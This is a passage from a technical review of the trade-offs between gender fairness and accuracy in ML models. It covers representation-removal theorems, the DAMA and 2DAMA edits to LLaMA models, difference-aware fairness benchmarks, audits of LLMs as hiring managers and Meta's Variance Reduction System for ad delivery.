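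To see why, note that each group is a mixture of people with a positive outcome and people with a negative one. Under separation, both groups mix the same two distributions, P₁ for positive outcomes and P₀ for negative ones, in different proportions:

group a: p_a P₁ + (1 − p_a) P₀

group b: p_b P₁ + (1 − p_b) P₀

The difference between the groups is (p_a − p_b)(P₁ − P₀). Independence requires this to be zero, and since the base rates differ, P₁ must equal P₀. The representation then has the same distribution whatever the outcome, so it can't help predict the outcome.

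For partial removal, Smola and Smola proved that

predictive signal ≤ (ε + ρ) / |p_a − p_b|

where ε measures the departure from independence and ρ the departure from separation. For a yes-or-no decision, ε is the gap in selection rates. The false positive rate is the share of people with a negative outcome whom the model wrongly accepts, and ρ is the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates. The predictive signal is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, which is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for a guess.

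With base rates of 60% and 40%, a predictive signal of 0.5 therefore requires a total unfairness, ε + ρ, of at least 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. The developer can choose which kind of unfairness to accept:

| Program | Men: true and false positive rates | Women: true and false positive rates | Selection rates, men and women | ε | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal error rates | 80%, 30% | 80%, 30% | 60%, 50% | 0.1 | 0 |
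| Equal selection rates | 75%, 25% | 85%, 35% | 55%, 55% | 0 | 0.1 |

To equalise the selection rates, the program has to be more lenient with women, so an unqualified woman has a 35% chance of acceptance and an unqualified man 25%.

A developer can also give up predictive signal for fairness gradually. If the program with equal error rates rejected a random half of all applicants, its predictive signal would fall to 0.25 and the gap in selection rates to 5 points. Once error rates are equal, each further one-point cut in the gap loses the same amount of signal. For a model that starts with unequal error rates, the first cuts can lose less signal per point, much as in the nurse example.

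### Encoders tested against the bound

Smola and Smola tested three kinds of encoder against this bound on three datasets. In Adult, which contains US census records, the outcome is income, and the base rates for men and women differ by 0.199. In COMPAS, which contains court records, the outcome is reoffending within two years, and the base rates for Black and white defendants differ by 0.132. In the third dataset, the outcome is income, and the base rates for white and non-white Californians differ by 0.086.

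Smola and Smola trained three kinds of encoder with varying penalty weights, then trained a classifier on each resulting representation. The first kind was trained against an adversary, using Edwards and Storkey's method. The second was penalised for the distance between the groups' representations. The third assigns each person, in varying proportions, to a set of learned prototypes, and was penalised for differences between the groups' average assignments.

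No result exceeded the bound, but as the paper notes, this isn't evidence for the theorem, because the inequality holds by algebra for any set of predictions. Most results fell well below the bound, which is a more useful finding because it shows that the encoders gave up more predictive signal than their level of fairness required.

A simpler method did better. It scores everyone with an ordinary model, then sets a separate and partly random threshold for each group. On Adult, the highest predictive signal that thresholds could achieve was 0.63 in one group and 0.73 in the other. Equalising the error rates lowered the higher figure to 0.63 and left the other unchanged. The same pattern appeared in all ten random splits of each dataset. However, the method requires each person's group at decision time, which a representation free of gender is supposed to make unnecessary.

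The paper's title refers to a related theorem about testing. If a representation can take infinitely many values, two groups can match on any finite list of comparisons and still differ in a way the list doesn't cover. Smola and Smola demonstrated this by matching the groups on the average of every input feature. By LEACE's theorem, equal averages prevent any linear classifier from telling the groups apart, but a more general statistical test still distinguished them on all three datasets.

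### When the recorded outcomes are biased

All of these proofs about accuracy count errors against the recorded outcome. If the record is biased, a prediction that contradicts it may be right. Suppose 60% of both the men and the women in the hiring example were qualified, but managers had marked a third of the qualified women as unqualified. The recorded qualification rates would then be 60% for men and 40% for women. A program that made no mistakes about who was qualified would accept 60% of each group, but judged by the records it would be wrong about 20% of the women, which is exactly Zhao and Gordon's minimum.

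Blum and Stangl (2019) proved in *Recovering from Biased Data* that a fairness constraint can sometimes recover the best classifier from biased data. They assume that the groups have the same true base rate and that the best classifier is wrong equally often in both. They also assume that the bias affects qualified women at random, either dropping them from the data or marking them as unqualified.

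Suppose 80% of the women whom the best classifier accepts are qualified, but half of the qualified women are marked as unqualified in the records. Only 40% of the accepted women then appear qualified, so ordinary training produces a classifier that rejects all women. Blum and Stangl propose equal opportunity as a remedy, which requires equal true positive rates for men and women. The best classifier still satisfies this constraint on the biased records, because random mislabelling doesn't change the share it accepts of the women still marked as qualified.

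Under the constraint, a classifier that rejected all women would have to reject all men too, which would make it too inaccurate if men were a large part of the data. If women make up at most a quarter of the data and the best classifier's error rate is below one third, the method works however common the mislabelling is, as long as it doesn't affect every qualified woman.

Other constraints can fail under the same assumptions. If half of the qualified women are missing from the data, the best classifier accepts a smaller share of the remaining women than of the men, which violates demographic parity. If the records mark qualified women as unqualified, accepting them counts as a false positive, so requiring equal false positive rates also excludes the best classifier. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the positive result to more general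 data, provided that the best classifier is fair and the bias meets certain conditions.

Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019), in *Unlocking Fairness*, tested the argument by simulation. They treated the COMPAS records as the truth, selected a subset in which both groups reoffended equally often, and created biased labels for training. Fairer classifiers were less accurate on the biased labels but more accurate on the original ones. When the team kept the real difference in base rates, fairness at first lowered accuracy even on the original labels, and raised it only after they had added enough label bias. *ABCFair* (2024) similarly found, on a school performance dataset with both biased and unbiased labels, that methods that looked better on the biased labels did worse on the unbiased ones.

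The inputs can be biased as well as the labels. *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?* (Dutta, Wei and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which half of each group is qualified and qualified applicants average 4 on an exam in both groups. Unqualified applicants average 0 in the privileged group and 1 in the disadvantaged group, and scores have a standard deviation of 1 around each average. The exam therefore separates qualified from unqualified applicants less well in the disadvantaged group. With the most accurate pass marks, 2.3% of qualified applicants fail in the privileged group, where the mark is 2, and 6.7% fail in the disadvantaged group, where it is 2.5.

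Lowering the disadvantaged group's pass mark to 2 equalises these rates but raises that group's overall error rate from 6.7% to 9.1%. On a better exam, where unqualified applicants averaged 0 in both groups, 2 would be the most accurate pass mark for everyone.

Dutta and colleagues proved that ideal data of this kind always exist in their model. The proof doesn't show that the ideal data describe the real applicants, and several different ideal datasets may fit, so a developer still needs outside evidence of bias. The researchers also proved that collecting another measurement, such as an interview score, makes a group's qualified and unqualified members easier to distinguish if and only if it adds information about the outcome.

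The proofs hold for whatever outcome the developer chooses to predict, so the objection about biased records doesn't refute them. It does change which base rates matter. When the label is a judgement, such as a manager's rating, the recorded gap may come from bias and the apparent loss may not be real. The objection is weaker for Bias in Bios, where the label is the person's actual occupation. Some occupations in that dataset have more women than men. A classifier that misses female nurses to even out the numbers is wrong about those women, even if the imbalance has unfair causes.

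### Removing gender within each outcome class

Zhao and Gordon's minimum applies only when selection rates have to be equal. A developer who drops that requirement can remove gender only among people with the same outcome. Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019), in *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*, do this with two adversaries. In the hiring example, one would try to tell qualified men from qualified women, and the other would do the same for unqualified applicants:

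total loss = task error − λ × (adversary's error among the qualified + adversary's error among the unqualified)

All three errors are balanced error rates, which give rare classes the same importance as common ones.

If the representation has the same distribution for men and women within each outcome class, every classifier built on it has the same error rates for both. The gap in selection rates then equals the gap in base rates multiplied by the predictive signal, so it can't exceed the gap in base rates. A perfect classifier, which would accept 60% of the men and 40% of the women, is possible again.

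For biographies, this kind of adversary would compare female nurses with male nurses. The encoder would learn to remove pronouns, but it could keep a word like "ward" if the word were more common in women's biographies only because more of the women were nurses. With an ordinary adversary, the encoder would learn to remove "ward" too. Ravfogel and colleagues used similar reasoning when they trained each INLP classifier on a single occupation.

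On a balanced dataset, Zhao and colleagues' method kept more accuracy than earlier methods for learning fair representations. On an imbalanced dataset, it was the only method that gave both groups the same overall error rate, but it lost accuracy.

The method depends on the outcome labels, so if the records mark some qualified women as unqualified, the adversary pushes their representations towards those of unqualified men. The method also protects against bias only for the outcome used in training. Someone who reused the hiring representation to predict loan repayment could still find gender differences among people with the same repayment history. *Impossibility results for fair representations* proved that no representation that allows accurate predictions is fair for every task, so a company that shares one representation with many users can't rely on this method to make every use fair.

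### Open-ended text

These theorems about accuracy concern yes-or-no outcomes, but a language model chooses each word from tens of thousands, and several may be acceptable. The theorems can still apply to a single choice between two words. Suppose "she" is the right pronoun 99% of the time after "My sister said that" and 1% of the time after "My brother said that", and "he" is right otherwise. If a model chose "she" equally often in both cases, its error rates for the two cases would add up to at least 98%. Deleting gender completely would therefore make the model much less accurate, but these errors come from losing factual information about gender, which the developer would want to keep anyway.

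The theorems are much less useful for stereotypes. In a story about a nurse of unstated gender, either pronoun is correct, so there is no error rate to bound. There is also no true base rate for fictional nurses, so the developer has to decide what share of them should be women. Departing from the share in the training corpus raises the cross-entropy, as in the nurse example. But reporting bias can distort that share, so the extra cross-entropy can overstate the real loss, just as errors measured against a biased manager's ratings can.

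## Tests of the useful information that is lost

The proofs set a minimum for the accuracy that a model loses when it can't use gender. Experiments show how much accuracy real methods lose and which information they remove. The most obvious loss is factual gender, such as the knowledge that a king is a man. Researchers were already trying to protect this knowledge in word embeddings. Kaneko and Bollegala, in *Gender-preserving Debiasing for Pre-trained Word Embeddings*, treated feminine, masculine, neutral and stereotypical information separately so that they could remove only the stereotypes. This is harder in a language model, where factual gender and stereotypes mix within a sentence. In "The nurse lost her keys", the model should disregard the stereotype about nurses but still use the word "her".

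### Separating stereotypes from pronouns

In *Don't Forget About Pronouns*, Limisiewicz and Mareček (2022) looked for signals of both stereotypes and factual gender in sentences like "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she was caring". They hid "nurse" and "she" from the model, then revealed one of them. If revealing "nurse" makes the model more likely to predict "she", the model is using a stereotype. If revealing "she" changes which noun the model predicts, the model is using factual gender.

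They then trained a probe on the resulting changes in the model's representations. The probe rotates each representation into new coordinates and learns how much each coordinate matters for each signal. In the three models they tested, the stereotype occupied between 18 and 80 coordinates. One filter sets all of these to a constant, and a second sets all of them except those that matter more for factual gender than for the stereotype.

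The table shows the effect of filtering the last layer of BERT-base and of ELECTRA, a smaller model. The two "shift" columns measure how strongly revealing a noun changes the model's preference between "he" and "she", as a mean squared log ratio. Ideally the shift is zero for neutral nouns such as job titles and stays high for gendered nouns such as "king". The last two columns show how accurately the model restores a hidden pronoun in paragraphs where a name usually reveals the person's gender.

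| Model and filter | Shift, neutral nouns | Shift, gendered nouns | Accuracy, male pronouns | Accuracy, female pronouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, none | 0.504 | 6.177 | 75.2% | 71.2% |
| BERT-base, all stereotype coordinates | 0.136 | 2.914 | 73.3% | 53.1% |
| BERT-base, factual gender spared | 0.184 | 3.780 | 73.4% | 58.4% |
| ELECTRA, none | 0.367 | 1.360 | 68.0% | 62.4% |
| ELECTRA, all stereotype coordinates | 0.124 | 0.100 | 73.1% | 28.0% |
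| ELECTRA, factual gender spared | 0.186 | 0.901 | 75.7% | 64.2% |

The first filter cut ELECTRA's stereotype score by two-thirds, but it also more than halved accuracy on female pronouns and raised accuracy on male ones. Without information about factual gender, the model mostly predicted "he", a new bias that the stereotype score doesn't show. Sparing the shared coordinates fixed this in ELECTRA but recovered less than a third of the lost accuracy in BERT-base.

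The best result came from filtering four layers of BERT-large while trying to spare factual gender. The shift for neutral nouns fell from 0.099 to 0.010, and overall pronoun accuracy rose from 79.9% to 80.1%. Limisiewicz and Mareček suggest that stereotypes had caused some of the model's pronoun errors. But even in this case, the shift for gendered nouns fell from 1.363 to 0.292.

They also point out that any method of this kind leaves factual gender in the representation, so a classifier trained on biased data, such as the Bias in Bios biographies, could still learn to use it.

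### DAMA: editing a larger model

Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2023), in *Debiasing Algorithm through Model Adaptation*, moved on to LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. To find which layers carry the stereotype, they added random noise to the job title in a prompt, then restored the original output of one layer at a time and checked whether the preference for "he" or "she" returned. They chose feed-forward layers (which process each token separately) in the upper middle of the network, because these seemed to carry the stereotype with less factual gender information than the lower layers.

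Their method, DAMA, edits about a third of the network's layers. At each one it

1. records the vector that enters the layer's final step on prompts like "The salesperson laughed because"
2. searches for the output vectors that would make the model continue with "he", "she" or "they"
3. finds the directions in which the prompts best predict those outputs
4. multiplies the layer's weights by a projection that deletes these directions.

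The edited model has the same size and speed as the original.

To measure both signals at once, the team used human ratings of how male or female each profession word is by stereotype (s) and by definition (f), on a scale from −1 for female to 1 for male. "Lifeguard" has s = 0.6 and f = 0. They then fitted the equation

P(he) − P(she) = a_s × s + a_f × f + b

In the 7-billion-parameter model, a_s was 0.235, so the stereotype about lifeguards gave "he" a lead of 14 percentage points. An ideal edit would reduce a_s to zero and leave a_f unchanged.

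| LLaMA model | Stereotype coefficient a_s | Factual coefficient a_f |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 0.235 → −0.005 | 0.320 → 0.038 |
| 13 billion | 0.270 → 0.148 | 0.351 → 0.222 |
| 30 billion | 0.265 → 0.105 | 0.343 → 0.172 |
| 65 billion | 0.249 → 0.185 | 0.316 → 0.251 |

In the smallest model, DAMA removed the effect of the stereotype and 88% of the effect of factual gender. In the other three models, the stereotype coefficient fell by 26% to 60% and the factual one by 21% to 50%, so the edit was barely selective.

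General tests barely detected this loss. The smallest model lost less than one point on easy science questions, and its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose only from 26.1 to 28.9. Few sentences in either test depend on knowing that a queen is a woman. Fine-tuning the same model to choose pronouns at random kept 82% of the factual coefficient and removed 39% of the stereotype, but almost doubled perplexity, to 51.1.

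### 2DAMA: protecting factual gender

The same team tried to correct this in *Dual Debiasing* (Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil, 2025). Their new method, 2DAMA, finds the directions with LEACE and adds a second set of prompts about people whose gender is a matter of fact, using 13 pairs such as "king" and "queen". It then compares how strongly each direction varies with the stereotype and with factual gender, and leaves unchanged those in which the stereotype's part is below a threshold t.

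They proved that erasing the stereotype leaves factual gender intact if the two signals lie in perpendicular directions and are independent given the representation. They don't expect real models to meet these conditions. In Llama-2-13B, factual gender was concentrated in a few strong directions, while the stereotype was spread over hundreds of weak ones. With t = 0.05, 2DAMA spared 12 to 22 directions in each edited layer and deleted 304 to 782. This erased about 99% of the covariance between the representation and the stereotype, but also 54% to 69% of its covariance with factual gender.

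The next table compares 2DAMA with the same edit without protection.

| Model | a_s: original | Unprotected | 2DAMA | a_f: original | Unprotected | 2DAMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.234 | 0.118 | 0.128 | 0.311 | 0.171 | 0.187 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.244 | 0.098 | 0.119 | 0.322 | 0.159 | 0.206 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.262 | 0.084 | 0.140 | 0.333 | 0.157 | 0.209 |

2DAMA kept 60% to 64% of the factual coefficient, compared with 47% to 55% for the unprotected edit. However, it also left more of the stereotype, and a developer might get the same result by applying the unprotected edit at less than full strength. If both coefficients shrink in step, a partial edit that left Llama-3-8B with a stereotype coefficient of 0.140 would leave a factual coefficient of about 0.212, slightly better than 2DAMA. By the same calculation, the protection made almost no difference in Llama-2-7B and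 a clear difference only in Llama-2-13B, where the factual coefficient was 0.206 instead of 0.182.

2DAMA looks better on WinoBias. It narrowed the gap between stereotyped and counter-stereotyped sentences about as much as the unprotected edit did in all three models, while keeping more factual gender information. In Llama-3-8B, for example, 2DAMA reduced the gap from 36.8 to 18.7 points.

### Gender in translation

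Losing factual gender matters more in languages that mark it on most nouns. A translator into German must choose between "der Arzt" and "die Ärztin" for "the doctor", and a pronoun later in the English sentence often shows which is right. Limisiewicz and colleagues tested this with ALMA-R, a translation model with 13 billion parameters, on sentences adapted from WinoBias. The score is F1 for the gender of the translated job title. The stereotype gap is the difference in F1 between sentences that fit the stereotype and those that go against it, and the male–female gap is the difference between sentences about men and those about women. Both gaps are ideally zero. The last column is an automatic rating of overall translation quality from English.

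| Language and edit | Stereotype gap | Male–female gap | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| German, none | 30.5 | 3.7 | 86.7 |
| German, unprotected | 20.5 | 10.0 | 85.3 |
| German, 2DAMA, t = 0.05 | 22.6 | 3.3 | 85.1 |
| German, 2DAMA, t = 1 | 22.1 | −10.1 | 85.4 |
| Czech, none | 26.3 | 2.1 | 89.7 |
| Czech, unprotected | 21.6 | 17.7 | 88.6 |
| Czech, 2DAMA, t = 0.05 | 18.0 | 14.6 | 88.5 |
| Czech, 2DAMA, t = 1 | 22.4 | 7.2 | 88.8 |

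In Czech, every edit reduced stereotyping but made the model worse at translating sentences about women relative to those about men. The strongest protection left a gap of 7.2 points, more than three times the original. In German, the same setting overcorrected, and the model did better on sentences about women by 10 points. The team also tested Russian, for which they had written no prompts. Edits based on the other languages cut the stereotype gap from 10.2 points to between 1.3 and 7.0, but widened the male–female gap from 25.7 to between 31.3 and 33.4.

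As with ELECTRA's pronouns, the edit probably weakened the model's use of "she" in the source sentence, so the model defaulted to masculine forms more often. The overall quality score fell by less than two points and would not have revealed this.

### Questions whose answer depends on the group

Debiasing can also make a model deny real differences between groups, such as the fact that US law made only men subject to the draft. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 treat any difference between groups as bias. A model that ignored group membership could get a perfect score on those 32.

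They therefore built eight benchmarks of 2,000 questions each. Four are descriptive, with answers that depend on facts about religion, employment, US law or asylum. The other four are normative, with answers that depend on a stated value, such as the view that an assumption does more harm if it matches a stereotype. In each benchmark, the correct answer distinguishes between two groups in half of the questions and treats them alike in the other half.

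The researchers defined two scores. Difference awareness is the share of questions in the first half that a model answers correctly. Contextual awareness is the number of those correct answers divided by the sum of that number and the number of questions in the second half where the model wrongly picked out a group. A model that correctly distinguishes the groups in 600 of the first 1,000 questions and wrongly does so in 200 of the other 1,000 scores 0.6 for difference awareness and 600/(600 + 200) = 0.75 for contextual awareness. Guessing gives one-third on both.

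Of the ten models tested in late 2024, GPT-4o and Gemma-2-9B scored highest on existing fairness tests, with at least 0.95 out of 1. On the new benchmarks, they rarely scored above 0.75. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness.

Wang and colleagues then added one of four debiasing instructions to the prompt, such as a request to avoid stereotypes, and retested three of the larger models. Difference awareness fell in nearly every case, most of all on the normative questions. Some models that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation now said that neither gender was. Difference awareness didn't fall on the asylum questions, perhaps because the instructions made the models less willing to refuse both groups. Instructions to pay more attention to differences led models to distinguish groups when they shouldn't.

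This is only indirect evidence about training penalties, because an instruction doesn't change a model's weights. The scores also combine gender with race, religion and other attributes. But a penalty that favours equal treatment everywhere encourages the same behaviour as these instructions, and users can't remove it by editing the prompt.

Medicine, which the benchmarks leave out, has clear cases where sex changes the right answer. In 2013 the US Food and Drug Administration halved the recommended dose of the sleeping drug zolpidem for women, from 10 to 5 milligrams for ordinary tablets, because women eliminate the drug more slowly and can still be impaired the next morning. A penalty like HEIMAT's, which acts on any difference between prompts that vary only in the group they mention, would treat a chatbot's correct recommendation of different doses for men and women as bias.

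### Equal shares or real ones

Even for jobs, a 50/50 split is not always the right target. *LLM Bias Detection and Mitigation through the Lens of Desired Distributions* (Shrestha and Srinivasan, 2025) defines bias as the distance from whatever split the developer wants. It compares two targets across 225 occupations, an equal split and the actual split in 2024 US labour statistics. The bias score is half the KL divergence from the desired split to the model's, averaged over occupations. In the statistics, 92% of dental assistants are women. For this occupation, a model that predicts 50% women scores 0 against the equal target and 0.21 against the actual one, while a model that predicts 92% scores 0.31 and 0 respectively.

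Shrestha and Srinivasan fine-tuned models to lower this score. For the real-world target, they split occupations into male-dominated, female-dominated and balanced groups, and divided each group's loss by its running average. This kept the group with the largest errors, the male-dominated one in BERT, from dominating training. They also added the ordinary word-prediction loss with an adjustable weight.

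An equal split was much easier to reach than the real one. In BERT-base and two related models, training removed over 98% of the deviation from an equal split but only 60% to 67% of the deviation from the real one. The equal target requires only the rule "always 50/50", whereas the real target requires knowledge about each occupation, including those held back for testing. The loss on ordinary text rose by 2% to 15% with the equal target and by 5% to 28% with the real one.

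A bias score can be misleading on its own. AttenD, an older method run for comparison, removed 99.7% of BERT-base's deviation from equality but raised the word-prediction loss from about 0.5 to 10.8. Giving every word in BERT's vocabulary the same probability would produce a lower loss, 10.3. The model showed almost no gender preference because it could no longer predict words usefully.

Before training, Llama-3.1-8B scored almost zero against the equal target and 0.118 against the real one. Training reduced the second score to 0.051. The near-zero score doesn't mean the model is free of stereotypes, because the same model almost always made electricians men in the study by Bouchouchi and colleagues. Shrestha and Srinivasan compare the loss on whole sentences. If that loss is an average over words, swapping one gendered word for another changes it very little.

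The choice of target depends on the model's purpose. A model that answers questions about the workforce should give the real figures, not an equal split. Stories don't have to match the real figures, so a developer may prefer an equal split or something in between. Neither target helps when the text states the gender of a particular dental assistant.

### When a model fails to notice race

A model may also need to represent an attribute to avoid bias about it. *Aligned but Blind* makes this argument about race, based on experiments with Llama 3. The researchers wrote 9,232 prompts about stereotypes that link Black people with weapons, guilt and negative traits. Explicit prompts asked whether the model agreed with such a link. Implicit prompts asked it to match the words "black" and "white" with words like "revolver" and "wallet".

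In the 70-billion-parameter model, alignment (the training that makes a model helpful and harmless) cut explicit bias from 49.6% to 8.1%, but implicit bias rose from 64.1% to 91.4%. An unbiased model would score 50% on the implicit measure. The aligned model's implicit bias score dropped to 38.5% when the researchers replaced "black" and "white" with names that suggest race, such as "DeShawn" and "Jake". When they made it clear that the words were colours, the score was 93.6%, close to the 91.4% without context. So the aligned model seemed to treat "black" and "white" as colours.

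To check this, they copied the 8-billion-parameter version's internal representation of "black" or "white" from an implicit prompt into a new prompt, where they asked whether a hidden word referred to race or colour. The copied representation shifted the aligned model's answer towards colour and the base model's answer slightly towards race.

They then restored the missing meaning by taking the representations of "black" and "white" from the phrase "Race: black and white" and inserting them into the implicit prompts. Implicit bias fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. The effect was strongest in the early layers and mostly vanished after layer 18. Fine-tuning on 431 examples that treat the words as racial terms worked better, as the table shows.

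| Fine-tuned layers | Implicit bias | Explicit bias | Bias on BBQ | Failure to give an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.3% | 61.1% | 46.5% | 0.7% |
| Early | 42.3% | 11.5% | 26.4% | 3.7% |
| Late | 58.7% | 15.1% | 40.7% | 17.4% |

The researchers propose that a model's safety training takes effect only when the model recognises that a question is about race. The experiments support the role of recognition but don't show that it activates the safety training. The fine-tuning examples also mentioned unequal treatment at work, so they may have taught the model to avoid bias as well as to notice race. Inserting the representations is a cleaner test, but it still left a little under half of the bias, measured from the unbiased score of 50%. The smaller model also differed from the larger one because its explicit bias was still 61.1% after alignment.

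It is unclear how far this account extends to gender. "Black" and "white" can also be read as colours, which lets a model process them without representing race, but "woman" and "she" have no such second meaning. *Aligned but Blind* acknowledges this difference and proposes studying how alignment changes the links between gendered words and occupations. The closest parallel is a text or image that hints at gender without stating it. In such cases, deleting a gender direction strengthened the male default that Marin-Llobet and colleagues had found, which fits the warning that removing an attribute can make bias worse. However, nothing suggests that the deletion disabled a safeguard. The deletions by Bouchouchi and colleagues reduced stereotyping, so keeping gender information does not always help.

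### Ways to keep what is useful

One remedy is to separate the factual gender signal from the stereotype, as 2DAMA does. Once the edit is complete, this method needs no decision about each input, but it can protect factual gender information only where the model stores it separately from the stereotype. The results for Llama suggest that much of this information overlaps with the stereotype.

Another way to preserve useful information is to limit where the penalty or edit applies. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Does Debiasing Inevitably Degrade the Model Performance*, adjusted only the input vectors of occupation words in GPT-2, which leaves words like "sister" mostly unchanged. They argue that correcting these vectors doesn't harm performance, but perplexity rose from 18.5 to 36.9 in the medium version, compared with 14.8 to 15.0 in the largest. The edit can also affect other words,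 because GPT-2 splits "jeweler" and "entertainer" into pieces and uses the same last piece for both.

Acmite's switch, which protected the model's general ability, is more flexible because its response depends on the whole question. But it responds to how closely a question resembles a stereotype, not to whether gender is relevant to the answer. For example, "Are most nurses women?" resembles a stereotype but has a factual answer. The low scores for contextual awareness suggest that models can't yet reliably tell by themselves when gender is relevant.

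The third remedy is to keep the signal and control how the system uses it. Wang and colleagues give the example of translating the Turkish sentence "o bir doktor", which doesn't specify gender. Google Translate offers both "she is a doctor" and "he is a doctor" and lets the user choose. This loses no information, and when the source states the gender, the program can follow it. But it works only where the developer controls the final output.

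For chatbots and translation systems, it seems better to start by applying the penalty only where a person's gender is not specified, because these systems constantly need facts about gender. A program that ranks job applications rarely needs an applicant's gender, so removing it loses much less useful information.

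## Hiring and advertising systems in use

Outside benchmarks, most public evidence on bias in hiring comes from audits, in which researchers give a model CVs that are identical except for the name or pronoun. Any systematic gap in the results must come from that difference, which avoids the dispute over base rates. The two audits below tested general-purpose language models, not the hiring products that companies build on them.

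### Language models as hiring managers

In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) used 120 real, anonymised CVs, five from each of 24 industries. They combined each CV with 25 typically male and 25 typically female names, and then with 25 gender-neutral names followed by "he/him", "she/her" or "they/them". In separate queries, they asked each model to rate the candidate's qualifications from 1 to 10, decide whether to hire the candidate, and set annual pay.

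Most of the seven models rated women as more qualified than men with the same CV, and overall the models were 14% more likely to hire women. But all except GPT-4 and Gemini recommended lower pay for women. The largest gap was in consulting, where Mistral recommended paying women 89 cents for every dollar paid to men. Across all industries, the gap was under 3 cents. The models date from 2023 and early 2024, so these figures don't describe current models.

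Gerszberg and colleagues tried two changes to the prompt. They asked the model to give reasons for its answer, or told it to uphold the company's values of diversity, equity and inclusion by evaluating everyone fairly. Neither change reliably reduced the bias. When candidates had male or female names, hiring rates differed significantly by gender in two of six models with the basic prompt and in five of six with the diversity statement, so the statement probably widened some gaps. Asking for reasons made the models 15% to 40% less likely to hire candidates overall.

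The study makes it hard to tell how much each remedy changed the bias, because its bias score is one minus the p-value (the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed). With about 6,000 answers to each question, small and large gaps can both score close to 1, so a remedy could halve a gap without improving the score.

### Editing race and gender directions in a hiring model

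In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) report gaps in interview rates by race and gender. They gave language models 111 CVs from IT workers, with names and pronouns that suggested a Black or White man or woman. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias. When the prompt had little other context, the average gaps in four open models were at most 2 percentage points.

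Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as Meta's name, the job's locations and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. The models now favoured Black and female candidates, despite the same instructions against bias. The commercial models GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so too, with average gaps of 6.6 to 8.9 points for race and 2.6 to 6.1 for gender. These gaps were similar when the description's passages about diversity were removed.

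For the open models, the researchers found race and gender directions using a separate set of synthetic decision scenarios. As the model processed a CV, they set the component of its activations along each direction to the midpoint between the two groups' averages, at every layer and every token. Setting the component to zero, as an ordinary projection does, had left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

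The table shows the gaps averaged over the four instructions when the prompt includes Meta's details. A positive gap is in favour of Black or female candidates. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Model | Race gap: before | After | Gender gap: before | After | MMLU: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 11.6 | −0.6 | 6.8 | 2.4 | 79.9% | 79.8% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 10.3 | 0.2 | 2.6 | 0.7 | 73.2% | 69.5% |
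| Gemma-3 27B | 3.8 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 77.3% | 76.2% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 2.1 | −0.5 | 0.3 | −0.5 | 75.7% | 75.2% |

The edit nearly closed the race gaps, but the evidence that it narrowed the gender gap is weaker. In the edited Gemma-3 12B, the gender gap was 5.4 points in favour of women under one instruction and 3.2 points in favour of men under another, which partly cancel out in the 0.7-point average. The average size of the gap, regardless of direction, fell only from 2.6 to 2.3 points.

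The edit also changed how strict some models were. Gemma-3 12B accepted 48% of White candidates and 59% of Black candidates before the edit, and 67% of both afterwards. Mistral went from accepting 34% and 46% to accepting 33% of both. An employer who checked only the racial gap in acceptance rates and the MMLU score would not have seen that Gemma had become much more lenient and Mistral stricter.

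In a further experiment, the researchers removed the names and added membership of a college's alumni network. Mistral and Gemma-3 12B favoured candidates from two historically Black colleges over those from two mostly White ones, by an average of 7.6 points. After the edit, the gap was 1.0 point in the other direction for Mistral and 2.1 for Gemma-3 12B. The edit therefore also reduced bias from a cue that normally remains in an anonymised CV. Karvonen and Marks aimed to make the decisions fair, not to erase race and gender from the representations, so their results don't show how much of that information a probe could still find.

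Both audits found a hiring bias in favour of women, whereas Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys used synthetic CV scores that favoured men. A penalty on any gap between the groups would work in either case, but a correction designed only to raise women's scores would have made the audited models more biased.

### How Meta adjusts who sees an ad

Meta has described in unusual detail how it corrects bias in a system in public use. In June 2022 the US government sued the company, alleging that its algorithms discriminated in determining which Facebook users saw housing ads. The court approved a settlement six days later. Under the settlement, Meta had to pay a civil penalty of $115,054, the maximum at the time, and it developed the Variance Reduction System (VRS), according to the Justice Department's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*

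VRS compares the people who could have seen an ad, given the advertiser's targeting, with those who did see it. For each ad, it calculates

gap = ½ Σ |group's share of the eligible audience − group's share of the ad's views|

Meta calls this gap the variance, although it is not statistical variance. If women make up half the eligible audience but receive 60% of the views, the gap is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 10%. Meta weights each person in the eligible audience by how many ads they saw in the previous 30 days, so heavy users count for more.

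Meta's technical paper *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) explains how VRS works. The system takes gender from users' profiles and estimates race from surnames and zip codes, using census statistics. Suppose 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are White, and a Black American is three times as likely as a White American to live in a certain zip code. The odds that a person with that surname and zip code is Black are then 40 × 3 to 60, or 2 to 1. The system sums such probabilities over batches of ad views and adds random noise to protect individuals' privacy.

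To narrow the gap, VRS changes the ad's chances in the auction that decides which ad a user sees:

total bid = advertiser's bid × VRS multiplier + quality score

Meta used reinforcement learning to train a controller to decide when to raise an ad's bid. The controller gains a point for each raised bid that leads to a view by someone in an under-served group, and loses a point if the viewer is in an over-served group. For example, suppose a housing ad has a bid of 4 and a quality score of 1, for a total of 5, and the best rival has a total of 6. The housing ad would lose, but multiplying its bid by 1.5 raises its total to 7, so it wins.

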